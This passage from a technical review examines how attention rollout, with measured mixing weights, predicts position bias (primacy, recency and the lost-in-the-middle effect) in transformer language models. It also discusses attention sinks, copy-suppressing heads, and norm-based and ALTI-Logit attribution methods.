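where the double bars denote length, taken over all positions together. This is the attention block's Shapley value in a game with two players, the block and the stream, where the payoff is length. The block adds $\lVert a \rVert$ if it joins first and $\lVert X + a \rVert - \lVert X \rVert$ if it joins second, and the formula divides the average by the final length. For a stream of length 10 and an update of length 2, $\lambda$ is 0.17 if they point the same way, 0.11 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they point in opposite directions. The calculation uses no measurement of token influence, so the researchers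 do not fit $\lambda$ to the bias that they want to predict. It does give every position in a layer the same value, even if attention changes some positions much more than others.

Herasimchyk and colleagues use this model to prove three results about networks of finite depth. The proofs assume that attention is monotone, meaning that for any cut-off $k$, a later position gives the first $k$ tokens no more total weight than an earlier position does. Evenly spread attention satisfies this, because position $i$ gives those tokens a total weight of $k/i$, which shrinks as $i$ grows. A head violates it if "said" attends only to itself and the later token "that" attends only to "The". The assumption is therefore unrealistic for single heads on single sentences, but it nearly holds for the matrices they apply it to, which average over heads and texts. At most one comparison in a million violates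 it for their ALiBi models and about 0.42% do for their RoPE models, by very small amounts.

Under this assumption, the causal mask shifts rollout scores toward early tokens as layers are added. An extra layer on top can move the walk's starting point earlier but never later, and a walk that starts earlier tends to finish earlier. In the three-token example with $\lambda = 1/2$, the first token's score rises from 0.17 after one layer to 0.32 after two.

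A stronger residual path (a lower $\lambda$) shifts weight toward recent tokens because the walk more often stays where it started. This is why adding the residual to the three-token example put the last token ahead.

Positional encodings that favour recent tokens also cause a drift toward recency. The proof keeps the content part of each attention score unchanged and adds a bonus that is larger for more recent tokens. ALiBi effectively does the same by penalising distant tokens more. RoPE has no separate term of this kind, so the proof does not cover it directly.

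None of this guarantees a U-shape, as Herasimchyk and colleagues show with another small example. The second of three tokens gives 99% of its attention to itself, and the third gives 98% of its attention to the second. If the mixing weights of very many layers add up to 2, the scores are about 0.02, 0.84 and 0.14, so the middle token scores by far the highest. The example satisfies the monotonicity assumption, and the mask and the residual path push in the predicted directions. The shape depends on how strong these forces are and on the attention pattern they act on.

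With even attention, a lopsided U-shape is almost certain. Herasimchyk and colleagues model the layers as a continuous flow and prove that the scores fall from the first token to the second-to-last, then jump at the last, if the sum of the mixing weights is less than roughly the number of tokens. That sum cannot exceed the number of layers, so any text with more tokens than the model has layers should meet the condition. But the rise at the end covers only the last token. If a real model favours the last twenty or thirty tokens, its attention must also favour recent positions, perhaps because of a positional encoding or a pattern learned in training.

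### When more depth leads to collapse

The same model gives an answer to the open problem. Under boundedness assumptions close to those of Wu and colleagues, Herasimchyk and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5.5 that the outcome depends on the sum of the mixing weights. If the sum grows without limit, the first token takes the entire score. If it stays finite, every token keeps a positive share of the score from its own position. For later tokens the bound is

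$$P^{(T)}_{ij} \le \exp\!\Bigl(-(j-1)\,\varepsilon \sum_{s=1}^{T} \lambda_s\Bigr)$$

The sum of the mixing weights is the average number of layers in which the walk follows attention. If that number is infinite, the walk has infinitely many chances to reach the first position, but if it is finite, the walk has some chance of never moving.

Uniform attention over three tokens illustrates both cases. The last token's attention weight on itself is 1/3, so each layer multiplies its score from its own position by $1 - \tfrac{2}{3}\lambda_t$. If $\lambda_t$ is 1/2 in every layer, the score falls to $(2/3)^{10}$, or about 0.017, after ten layers and approaches zero as more layers are added. If $\lambda_t$ starts at 1/2 and halves in each layer, the score levels off near 0.47.

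| Mixing weights | Token 1, after 10 layers | Token 2, after 10 layers | Token 3, after 10 layers | With unlimited layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in every layer | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.00002 | Token 1 takes everything |
| 1/2 in every layer | 0.905 | 0.078 | 0.017 | Token 1 takes everything |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.47 | Almost unchanged |

A residual stream alone does not prevent collapse, which still occurs with any constant mixing weight above zero. Abnar and Zuidema's rollout uses such a weight, so it would also collapse in an infinitely deep decoder.

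The implications for real models are less clear, because real models have finitely many layers. A ten-layer network with $\lambda = 0.1$ in every layer gives the three tokens scores of 0.30, 0.19 and 0.50. These are close to the scores for the halving schedule, because the mixing weights add up to about 1 in both cases. But if we kept adding layers to each network by the same rule, the one with constant weights would collapse and the other would not. Any finite list of mixing weights has a finite sum, so measurements on an existing model cannot show whether it would collapse as layers were added. Herasimchyk and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established this for the schedules they measured. For a finite model, the total amount of mixing matters more than the number of layers.

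The exponential bounds are also too loose to predict how far a real model has drifted. Herasimchyk and colleagues' proof guarantees a minimum weight of $1/(n e^M)$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $M$ is the largest possible difference between two attention scores in the same row. For 1,000 tokens and a difference of 10, the minimum is about 0.00000005. Even with no residual path, the bound would allow the last token to keep up to 99.6% of the rollout score after 80 layers. The actual rollout could be much closer to collapse, but a researcher has to compute it from the attention matrices to know.

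### Position bias before training

If the bias comes from the architecture, it should appear in a network that has learned nothing. Chowdhury tests this idea with even attention and a constant mixing weight $\alpha$, which plays the role of $\lambda$. For a long text and $H$ layers, he derives a density of influence at relative position $x$, where $x$ runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end and a density of 1 means an even share. Without a residual path, the density is

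$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

One layer gives a flat line. With more layers the density climbs ever more steeply toward the start. With the residual path, the formula becomes a sum over $r$, the number of layers in which the random walk follows attention:

$$\rho(x) = (1-\alpha)^H\, \delta(1-x) + \sum_{r=1}^{H} \binom{H}{r}\, \alpha^r (1-\alpha)^{H-r}\, \frac{1}{(r-1)!}\left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{r-1}$$

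The first term is a spike at the last token, which represents the walk that never moves.

Chowdhury calls the region between the two ends a "factorial dead zone", but that description fits his formulas only when there is no residual path. With 24 layers and no residual path, the density at the midpoint is below $10^{-26}$. With a residual path and a mixing weight of $\alpha = 0.1$, it is 0.46, almost half an even share. The spike at the last token also depends on $\alpha$. It receives 8% of the total influence at $\alpha = 0.1$ but only 0.000006% at $\alpha = 0.5$, and for any constant $\alpha$ it vanishes as layers are added. Primacy therefore follows from the mask and depth alone, but noticeable recency in a deep network requires a small $\alpha$.

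The formula works well for untrained networks, the case it was built for. Chowdhury measured gradient influence in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B model on texts of 2,048 tokens and found a rank correlation of 0.99 with his prediction. Removing RoPE hardly changed the influence profile, because an untrained network's queries and keys are random and stay random when rotated. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' result for RoPE, which assumes that queries and keys already point in similar directions. RoPE's preference for nearby tokens would then have to come from training.

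The U-shape remained in the pretrained version of the model, and the ratio of the highest to the lowest influence rose from about 100 to about 1,000. Chowdhury concludes that standard training does not overcome the bias built into the architecture. But the persistence of the shape does not show that its cause stayed the same. Training deepened the valley, so learned behaviour must contribute to it, and Wu and colleagues' second experiment suggests that biased training data could do so. Training also added influence that depends on content. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the pretrained model's influence profile had sharp spikes at the boundaries, while the untrained model's did not.

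Chowdhury also calls Herasimchyk and colleagues' argument partly circular, because they take their mixing weights from pretrained models. The objection is fair against the claim that architecture alone produces the bias, since training shapes both those weights and the attention patterns the researchers use for RoPE models. It has less force against the claim that rollout predicts influence, because the mixing weights are measured separately.

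### What MLPs and normalisation could change

All three theories leave out the MLP blocks, which can change how much a token's contribution matters once it has arrived. The usual defence is that an MLP processes each position separately, so it cannot open a new route between tokens. But suppose that "nurse" has a rollout score of 0.05 at the last position, and that an MLP adds a large vector favouring "she" whenever it detects even a trace of that word. "Nurse" then decides the answer despite its low score, while a token with a score of 0.6 may have no effect. Chowdhury accepts that the MLP's nonlinear function interacts with attention's mixing, since its input already contains the attention block's output. If such effects are unrelated to position, a theory of position bias could still hold on average over many texts, where the effects may cancel out, but they would not cancel out in a single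 prompt.

Normalisation is harder to dismiss because it can create its own position bias. Herasimchyk and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues (2026), who show in a simplified model that LayerNorm, a common form of normalisation, makes second-layer attention scores favour recent tokens, even with residual connections.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that the token vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and that the first layer replaces each with the average of itself and all earlier vectors. The averages at positions $j$ and $i$, with $j \le i$, have a dot product of $1/i$, so a second-layer head that scores positions by this dot product gives every $j$ the same score. But the average at position $j$ has length $1/\sqrt{j}$, so later averages are shorter. Normalising them all to length 1 changes the dot product to $\sqrt{j/i}$. At the fourth position,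 the head then scores positions 1 to 4 as 0.50, 0.71, 0.87 and 1, favouring the most recent tokens. This recency comes partly from one layer of the same causal masking that causes primacy over many layers.

Kim and colleagues' result does not refute Wu and colleagues' theorem, because it concerns attention scores in one layer and the theorem concerns influence accumulated over the whole network. The result matters most for theories that assume even attention, since they leave this preference out. A rollout computed from a trained model's attention weights already includes the preference, because normalisation happens before the head computes its scores. Herasimchyk and colleagues argue that they need no separate term for normalisation, since even their ALiBi rollouts, which ignore the content of the text, come close to measured influence. This is a reasonable argument for leaving normalisation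 out of a prediction, though it may still be a cause of the bias.

The theories also treat the attention weights as given. But changing "nurse" to "engineer" can change both the information that attention heads pass to later positions, which Chowdhury calls the value pathway, and where the heads attend, which he calls the score pathway. He shows that the score pathway is negligible in a wide untrained network, so rollout captures nearly all of a token's influence there. During training, the model learns to direct attention according to content. A token can then affect the output by redirecting attention, which the product of attention matrices does not measure.

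## How well rollout matches the position bias measured in real models

The parts of a model that these theories leave out may matter little on average. Researchers can check this by comparing the profile rollout predicts with the influence tokens actually have in a trained model.

### Predicted and measured influence

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared rollout with the position bias measured in ten pretrained models, which have 3 billion to 176 billion parameters and 28 to 80 layers. Five use ALiBi and five use RoPE. In the main test, they ran each model on 1,000 excerpts of 256 tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They measured the gradient influence of every position on the model's top prediction and averaged the results into one profile per model. They then repeated the test on two other text collections, which gave 30 model-dataset settings.

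Each measured profile was compared with three rollouts that differ only in the mixing weight λ. The first sets λ to 1, as in Wu and colleagues' theory, and the second sets it to 1/2, as Abnar and Zuidema did. The third, called adaptive, uses the Shapley formula to set λ for each layer.

The distance between two profiles is the normalised Wasserstein distance. If each profile is a row of sand piles, one pile per position, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one row into the other, where work means the amount of sand times how far it moves. For profiles $p$ and $q$ over $n$ tokens,

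$$W(p,q) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \bigl|F_p(k) - F_q(k)\bigr|$$

where $F_p(k)$ is the total share that $p$ gives to the first $k$ tokens. The distance is 0 for identical profiles and 1 if one puts everything on the first token and the other puts everything on the last. In the earlier three-token example, the rollouts with and without the residual are about 0.31 apart.

| Average distance from measured influence | λ = 1 | λ = 1/2 | Adaptive λ |
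|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, 256 tokens, three collections | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Blank-out, 256 tokens, FineWeb-Edu | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Gradients, 2,048 tokens, Wikipedia | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.10 |

In a 256-token text, a distance of 0.62 means that influence is, on average, about 158 positions away from where rollout predicts. Adaptive mixing reduces this error to about 23 positions. Rollout with adaptive mixing came closest in all 30 settings, with distances from 0.02 to 0.19. Measuring influence by blank-out instead of gradients gave nearly the same result, so the match does not depend on the weaknesses of gradients. The two influence measures differ by 0.06 on average, so no prediction could match both perfectly.

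The two baselines are easy to beat, however. Rollout with λ = 1 puts nearly all its weight on the first token, so its distance of 0.62 is roughly the average relative position of the measured influence. The published tables compare only the three mixing rules and omit a simpler baseline, a flat profile that gives every token an equal share. Its average position is 0.5, so its distance from the measured profile must be at least the difference between the two averages, about 0.12, and could be much more. On FineWeb-Edu, adaptive rollout certainly beats a flat profile for Falcon-RW-7B and MPT-30B, with distances of 0.03 and 0.02 against at least 0.16 and 0.11. For the RoPE models, the adaptive distances are between 0.09 and 0.12 and the flat profile's minimum is between 0.08 and 0.13, so the figures do not show which is closer. Adaptive rollout is probably closer there too, because a U-shaped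 measured profile is further from a flat one than this minimum.

Adaptive mixing's advantage over fixed mixing also shrinks for some models on longer texts. At 2,048 tokens, the three ALiBi models with about 7 billion parameters have distances of 0.14 to 0.16 with adaptive mixing and 0.15 to 0.20 with λ = 1/2. This is probably because ALiBi keeps each step of the random walk short, so in a long text the walk with λ = 1/2 often goes through every layer without reaching the first token. In deeper ALiBi models and in all the RoPE models, fixed mixing still matches the measured bias very poorly.

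### What the successful rollout contains

Besides using different mixing weights, the rollout in these tests differs from Abnar and Zuidema's in that it describes an average over texts. Herasimchyk and colleagues average λ and the attention matrices over the collection, then multiply the layers together. They compared this with computing a rollout for each text and averaging the results, and the difference was less than 0.007. The method can therefore predict an average profile, but not the profile of a single prompt.

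For the ALiBi models, the researchers also remove the content of the text from the attention scores. Only the causal mask and the distance penalty remain, and with $H$ heads whose penalties are $m_1, \dots, m_H$, the matrix is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{e^{-m_h (i-j)}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{-m_h (i-k)}} \qquad \text{for } j \le i$$

Anyone can compute this matrix from the model's published design and one measured quantity, λ. The close match is good evidence that the mask, the penalty and the strength of attention relative to the residual stream are enough to produce most of the average profile. The test did not use an ALiBi model's attention weights, so the match is not evidence that those weights show which tokens matter. Leaving out content also makes the match worse for ALiBi models on longer texts. On Wikipedia, their average distance rises from 0.08 at 256 tokens to 0.13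 at 2,048, while for RoPE models it stays near 0.08.

The same removal is impossible for RoPE, because queries and keys without content would leave nothing to rotate. The researchers instead measure how much each token contributes to the attention block's output. Let $c_{ij}$ be the vector that all heads together carry from token $j$ to position $i$, including the value matrix and the output projection, and let $u_i$ be the sum of these vectors. The score is

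$$S_{ij} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lVert u_i \rVert_1 - \lVert u_i - c_{ij} \rVert_1\bigr)$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The score is the amount by which the output would shrink without token $j$, and rescaling each row to sum to 1 gives the matrix for the rollout. A token scores close to zero if the OV circuits write almost nothing for it, however much attention it gets, and exactly zero if its vector mainly cancels the others.

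These scores combine the QK and OV circuits, so the result for RoPE models does not support a rollout of attention weights alone. All three rollouts use the same matrices, so comparing them is a fair test of λ, but it does not show what ordinary attention weights would predict with the same λ.

The formula for λ also matters, especially for RoPE models, and the theory does not determine which one to use. A simpler formula divides the length of the attention block's output by the sum of that length and the length of the residual stream. Unlike the Shapley formula, it does not account for whether the output points with the stream or against it. Using it raises the average distance on FineWeb-Edu from 0.10 to 0.24. Nearly all of the increase comes from the RoPE models, where the distance rises from 0.11 to 0.36, but three of the five ALiBi models do better with the simpler formula.

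### Turning attention up and down

Because a match between two profiles shows only an association, Herasimchyk and colleagues also intervened on six of the models. They multiplied the output of every attention block by 0.8 or 1.2, left the residual stream's path unchanged, and measured gradient influence again on 1,024 prompts per model. Before doing so, they used the unmodified model to calculate how λ should change and what rollout would then predict. Weaker attention should reduce the share of influence held by the first 26 positions and increase the share held by the last 26, and stronger attention should do the opposite.

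All 24 changes went in the predicted direction, although four were so small that their 95% confidence intervals included zero. The 24 comparisons are not independent, because when the start of a text loses influence the end often gains it, and scaling attention down has the opposite effect to scaling it up. The evidence is therefore closer to six independent successes, one for each model, than to 24.

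The predicted sizes were much less accurate. With attention scaled by 0.8, rollout predicted that the last 26 positions of SmolLM3 would gain 9.6 percentage points of influence, but they gained 0.9. For MPT-7B, the predicted gain was 8.9 points and the measured gain was 1.6. The prediction held the attention matrices fixed. In the real model, a weaker attention block changes the vectors that later layers receive, and so changes where their heads attend. The product of attention matrices leaves out this effect, which here appears to counteract most of the direct effect of the scaling.

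The experiment supports the causal claim that the strength of attention relative to the residual stream affects position bias. Scaling a block's output changes how much its heads add to the residual stream, but it does not test whether the positions they attend to cause the bias.

### Influence layer by layer

*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* appears at first to contradict the theory, which holds that depth favours early tokens. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh found that recency bias grows steadily with depth and that primacy bias is weak.

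They used layer conductance, a gradient method that measures how much the vector at each position in a given layer contributes to the prediction. The method starts from an input whose embeddings are all zero and raises them gradually to their real values, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. For position $s$ in layer $\ell$, the conductance is

$$C_\ell(s) = \sum_{d} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}}{\partial \alpha}\; d\alpha$$

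where $f$ is the logit of the next token and $h_{\ell,s,d}$ is entry $d$ of the vector at that position. The first factor is the sensitivity of the logit to the entry, and the second is how fast the entry changes as the input fades in.

Certain words tend to start sentences, so a simple average over texts would mix the effect of a position with the effect of the words found there. Rahimi and colleagues avoided this by sliding a ten-word window along each text one word at a time, so the same words appear in all ten positions. They applied the method to GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B, using eight texts from stories, encyclopedia articles and scientific abstracts, plus a scrambled copy of one story.

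At each layer, the profiles from different texts, including the scrambled story, had correlations above 0.99. This supports the view that the average profile depends on the model and not on the text. The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because ten-point profiles that all have one tall peak at the end will correlate strongly even if they differ elsewhere. The type of word also had some effect, with function words such as "the" and "of" showing more recency than nouns and verbs, which showed more primacy.

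In the early layers, the last two words of the window had 30% to 40% of the conductance, compared with 20% if it were spread evenly. Their share rose through the layers until nearly all the conductance was on the last word. The first two words had slightly more than an even share in the early layers of Llama-3 and GPT-Neo, and less in Phi-2. The pattern was the same with 50-word windows, but the dip in the middle was deeper.

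The conductance results do not contradict rollout, because rollout estimates how much of each input token reaches a position, while conductance measures how much a position in a given layer affects the output. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction only from the vector at the final position. All the conductance there must therefore be on that position, regardless of what the model has learned or how much of the vector's content came from the first token.

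The random walk makes the relation exact for the simplified model. The counterpart of conductance at layer $\ell$ is the walk's position when it gets there, whose probabilities are the last row of

$$R^{(L)} R^{(L-1)} \cdots R^{(\ell+1)}$$

The full rollout continues the product down to layer 1. The walk never moves to a later token as it goes down through the layers, so recency must increase toward the higher layers. In the three-token example with λ = 1/2, the last token's share is 0.44 at the input, 0.67 after the first layer and 1 after the second. So rollout predicts the trend that Rahimi and colleagues found. "Depth" can mean the number of layers in a network or a layer's position within it. Adding layers shifts the influence of the input tokens toward the start, but within one network, conductance shifts toward the end at higher layers.

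This agreement is only weak support for rollout, because almost any account of a causal transformer would predict the same trend. A stronger test would compare rollout with conductance at the lowest layers, in the same models and on the same windows. Existing measurements at those layers show a lopsided U in some models, but the primacy is slight, and in Phi-2 it is hard to find.

### The lost-in-the-middle effect

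Both sets of measurements concern influence on ordinary next-word prediction. Most of the practical interest in position bias, however, comes from measurements of how often models answer correctly. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. They varied the position of that passage and found that accuracy was usually highest when it came first or last. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by more than 20 points in the worst case, to below the 56.1% it achieved with no passages.

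They also tested a simpler task, in which the model had to find a random string in a list and return the string paired with it. Several models again did worst when the string was in the middle of the list, but Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every position. When the researchers put the request both before and after the list, the models did almost perfectly, but the same change hardly helped with the question-answering task.

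The effect is much smaller in some newer models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with 20 documents and 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, which is small enough to be partly sampling noise. Most models still had a faint U-shape. Position mattered less in models that write out long reasoning before answering. Some of the improvement may come from an easier test, because Li and colleagues chose the other documents at random, whereas Liu and colleagues chose passages that closely resembled the question.

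Accuracy still drops sharply on other tasks. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) describes a test that hides a school mathematics problem among solved problems in a text of about 8,000 tokens. With the problem in the middle, accuracy was 4% for a Qwen model, 22% for MiMo-v2-Flash and 40% for Kimi K2.5. Adding a second copy at the end brought all nine models within 4 points of their accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end. Putting the second copy in the middle instead raised Kimi K2.5's accuracy to 92% but did not improve the Qwen model's.

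Position bias also depends on prompt length. *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) found no lost-in-the-middle effect across 11 model configurations in prompts of ten items and about 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, although the experiment could have missed a small effect.

### Why an influence profile does not explain lost accuracy

Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and retrieval to future work, and there are good reasons for caution before concluding from the two findings that models miss information in the middle because middle tokens have little influence. Chowdhury comes close to this conclusion when he calls the middle of the context "structurally hostile" to retrieval. There is some circumstantial support for it. Liu and colleagues found the middle dip in an instruction-tuned version of MPT-30B, and the adaptive rollout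 matches the base model's influence profile to within 0.02.

These measurements use the length of a gradient, which doesn't show whether a token pushes the model toward the right answer or away from it. A passage can therefore have great influence because it is misleading. The profiles also measure influence on the model's top prediction, which may be wrong.

Accuracy also depends on how strongly the other passages support a wrong answer, because the model gives the answer with the highest logit. Suppose the passage with the answer adds 6 to the correct answer's logit when it comes first and 3 when it is in the middle. If the other passages add 2 to a wrong answer's logit, the model is right at both positions and its accuracy curve is flat. If more misleading passages add 4, the model is right only when the passage with the answer comes first. That passage's influence on the correct answer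 follows the same curve with either set of other passages, so the difference in accuracy comes from their effect on the wrong answer.

The evidence fits this distinction. Influence profiles dip in the middle at 256 tokens and even at 50 words, but models often lose no accuracy on far longer prompts. Repeating the request before a list can remove the middle dip, even though the mask, number of layers and weights stay the same. This is probably because the model can then use the request as it reads each item. That effect depends on content, so an average over unrelated texts cannot capture it.

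Training can also change the accuracy curve while the architecture stays the same. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked Hunyuan-A13B as it trained further on long texts and found that the model came to have less difficulty with answers in the middle. The mask and the number of layers therefore cannot fully explain the curve. This result does not refute the adaptive rollout, since training may have changed λ and the attention patterns.

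Two studies trace the curve to what models learn. In one, another paper titled *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) found that training on tasks that require recall from the whole text produced primacy, training on tasks weighted toward the end produced recency, and training on both produced the U-shape. They also found that the architecture contributes, because causal processing and attention sinks (positions that attract attention whatever their content) encourage primacy.

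*Make Position Uninformative* (2026) examines the order of documents in training data. If a search engine always lists the most misleading documents first, a model trained on those lists can learn to discount the early positions. The paper reports that Vicuna-7B's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 51.3% when the answer moved from the first to the fifteenth of 20 documents, and that fine-tuning on data in which position carries no information made accuracy depend less on position in models with up to 32 billion parameters.

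These results are compatible with an architectural tendency that training strengthens or offsets. To find out how much of the lost accuracy this tendency causes, researchers would have to measure influence and accuracy in the same model on the same documents. They could then scale the attention blocks, as Herasimchyk and colleagues did, and see whether accuracy at each position rises and falls with influence.

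## What rollout leaves out, and measures that put it back

Rollout with measured mixing weights can match an average influence profile, but explaining a single prompt is harder. The formula leaves out the size of the vectors that heads pass on, whether those vectors make a given word more or less likely, differences between heads, the MLP blocks, and the word the researcher wants to explain. Any of these omissions can give a token a misleading score. Researchers have built measures that correct some of them.

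### Attention sinks and the size of what a head writes

Many heads give most of their attention weight to a token that carries almost no information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of these tokens, called attention sinks, and cites a finding that in Llama and similar models the first token frequently has the largest weight in 98% of heads. In BERT, the sinks are mostly markers that separate or label sentences, and in image models they are patches of background.

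The usual explanation is that softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, even when none of the tokens it can read is relevant. If the unneeded weight goes to a token with a short value vector, the head's output is small.

The survey defines a sink as a token that receives far more attention than the average token and contributes little information. To test the first condition, Su and colleagues add up the weights that each token receives from all positions and compare the total with the average. Each row of the attention matrix sums to 1, so that average is exactly 1. No token can therefore exceed their example threshold, 1,000 times the average, in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer. Testing the second condition requires evidence from outside the attention matrix, because a token can receive a weight of 0.9 whether or not it contributes much information.

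Suppose an attention head at the token "that" gives 0.9 of its weight to the first token and 0.1 to "nurse". Its OV circuit turns these two tokens into vectors of length 0.1 and 3, so the head writes a vector of length 0.09 from the first token and one of length 0.3 from "nurse". Rollout gives the first token nine times as much credit as "nurse", although "nurse" contributes more than three times as much to the head's output.

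A sink with a longer vector can still be useless for explaining why two prompts get different answers. Under a causal mask the first token attends only to itself, so its vector in every layer doesn't depend on the rest of the text. Many models put the same start marker in front of every prompt. A head that attends to this marker gets the same vector whether the prompt is about a nurse or an engineer. Only the weight on the marker can vary, and more weight there leaves less for the other tokens. Deleting the marker might also disrupt the model badly, because it was always present during training, so a sink can have a high blank-out score and still explain little of the difference between "she" and "he".

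### Heads that lower the probability of what they read

A large vector can also push the prediction away from the word that the head attends to. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) examines how GPT-2 Small completes a passage about two people, Yvette and Angie, that ends "Yvette decided to give a banana to", where the right answer is "Angie". Three heads in layers 10 and 11 attend to "Angie" and raise its logit relative to that of "Yvette", but two others, in layers 11 and 12, attend to the same name and lower it. McDougall and colleagues (2023) call this second behaviour copy suppression.

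Rollout treats heads that promote a token and heads that suppress it alike. Suppose one head gives "Angie" a weight of 0.8 and adds 4 to its logit, while a suppressing head gives it a weight of 0.4 and subtracts 1. If the suppressing head's weight and effect both double, the average weight on "Angie" rises from 0.6 to 0.8, but the net effect on its logit falls from 3 to 2. Similarly, if a researcher finds strong attention to "nurse" before the word "she", the heads responsible might be promoting the stereotype or suppressing it.

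### Head averages, MLP blocks and the word to be explained

Averaging across heads can hide large changes in where individual heads attend. Suppose that in a prompt mentioning a nurse and an engineer, one head moves its weights on the two words from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), and a second head does the reverse. The average is (0.5, 0.5) before and after. If the first head adds 4 to the logit of "she" for each unit of weight on "nurse", and the second head writes nothing that affects pronouns, the heads' contribution to that logit drops from 3.6 to 0.4 with no change in rollout. The emoji in Metzger and colleagues' sentence had little attention flow for the same reason.

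*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes the highest weight that any head gives each token, instead of averaging the heads, and multiplies these values across layers. This helps when one specialised head attends to an important word and the others don't. But it too fails in the example, because the highest weight is 0.9 for both words before and after the swap.

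MLP blocks do not appear in any attention matrix. Ferrando and colleagues write the output of an MLP block as a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$o = \sum_i k_i\, v_i, \qquad \Delta\text{logit}_w = \sum_i k_i\, (v_i \cdot U_w)$$

Here $v_i$ is row $i$ of the block's second matrix, $k_i$ is how strongly the current input activates that row, and $U_w$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of word $w$. They found one row that favours singular nouns after "this" or "that", so that "William described this" continues with "movie" rather than "movies". Another row favours plural nouns after "these" or "those". The deciding word in such sentences is the last token, so an MLP block at that position can act on it directly. Replacing "this" with "these" could therefore change the predicted noun even if every attention weight stayed the same.

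Rollout also gives input words the same scores for "she" as for "he", or for any other pair of outputs, so it cannot show which words favor one output over the other. In "A report about the Impressionists", for example, the word "report" should determine whether "has" or "have" follows, but other words may determine whether a verb comes next at all.

### Measuring vectors instead of weights

The simplest repair measures what a head writes instead of how strongly it attends. Ferrando and colleagues, building on work by Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), split the output of an attention block at position $t$ into one vector for each position $j$ that it reads:

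$$T_{t,j}(x_j) = \sum_{h} a^{h}_{t,j}\; \bar{x}_j\, W_V^{h} W_O^{h}$$

where $h$ runs over the heads and $\bar{x}_j$ is the normalised residual stream at position $j$. The sum of these vectors over all $j$, plus a constant, is exactly what the block adds to the stream. The norm-based score of position $j$ is the length $\lVert T_{t,j}(x_j) \rVert$.

Each head applies its own OV circuit before the sum, so the measure accounts for value size and differences between heads. In the sink example, it gives 0.09 to the first token and 0.3 to "nurse".

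Ferrando and colleagues compared several measures on 508 German–English sentence pairs in which people had marked which words translate each other. They trained a six-layer translation model, took the source word with the highest score as the model's match for each translated word, and counted disagreements with the human marks. The error rate was 48.6% for raw attention weights, 41.4% for vector norms, and 26.0% for a measure that also includes how each vector changes the logit of the translated word. The norms removed only about a seventh of the error, so vector size was a minor part of what attention weights missed. Agreement with people is evidence of plausibility, although in translation the matching source word is a reasonable guess at what the model used.

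The norm-based score measures only a vector's length, so a vector that promotes "Angie" scores the same as one of equal length that suppresses it. Two large vectors that cancel each other out also both score highly.

### ALTI and ALTI-Logit

Vector norms describe one layer. ALTI (aggregation of layer-wise token-to-token interactions), an earlier method by Ferrando and colleagues, extends this idea to the whole stack. It treats each vector as a mixture of the vectors in the layer below,

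$$x_i^{\,l} = \sum_j c^{\,l}_{i,j}\, x_j^{\,l-1}, \qquad M^{l} = C^{l}\, C^{l-1} \cdots C^{1}$$

where the shares $c^{\,l}_{i,j}$ in each row sum to 1 and the matrix $C^l$ collects them. The shares depend on how close each transformed vector comes to the layer's output, much like the scores that Herasimchyk and colleagues used for RoPE models. ALTI is therefore a rollout with better matrices. It still gives the same scores for every output word.

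ALTI-Logit adds the target. For each layer it calculates how much the vector read from each position adds to the logit of word $w$, then divides that amount among the input tokens according to $M$:

$$\Delta\text{logit}_{w \leftarrow s} = \sum_{l} \sum_{j} \bigl[\, T^{\,l}_{t,j}(x_j^{\,l-1}) \cdot U_w \,\bigr]\; M^{\,l-1}_{j,s}$$

In Ferrando and colleagues' worked example, the second and third positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The input word "upon" makes up half of the vector at the second position and a quarter of the one at the third, so it is credited with 5 + 1 = 6.

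To explain why a model gives one word a higher probability than another, a researcher subtracts the scores for the second word from those for the first. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 Small gives "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%, a logit difference of 3.1. ALTI-Logit identifies "report" as the word the model relies on for this difference. Two gradient measures and an erasure test identify other words, and disagree with one another.

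Ferrando and colleagues repeated the comparison on eleven sets of sentences in which a rule of grammar or a simple inference identifies the deciding word. They used GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and scored each method by how highly it ranked that word. ALTI-Logit did better than the gradient and erasure measures throughout. They also tested a version without the matrix $M$, which meant treating every position as if it still held only its own token. This version did about as well on most sets but fell behind when the deciding word was far from the prediction. So tracing the mixture back through the layers, as ALTI does following rollout, helped mainly over long distances.

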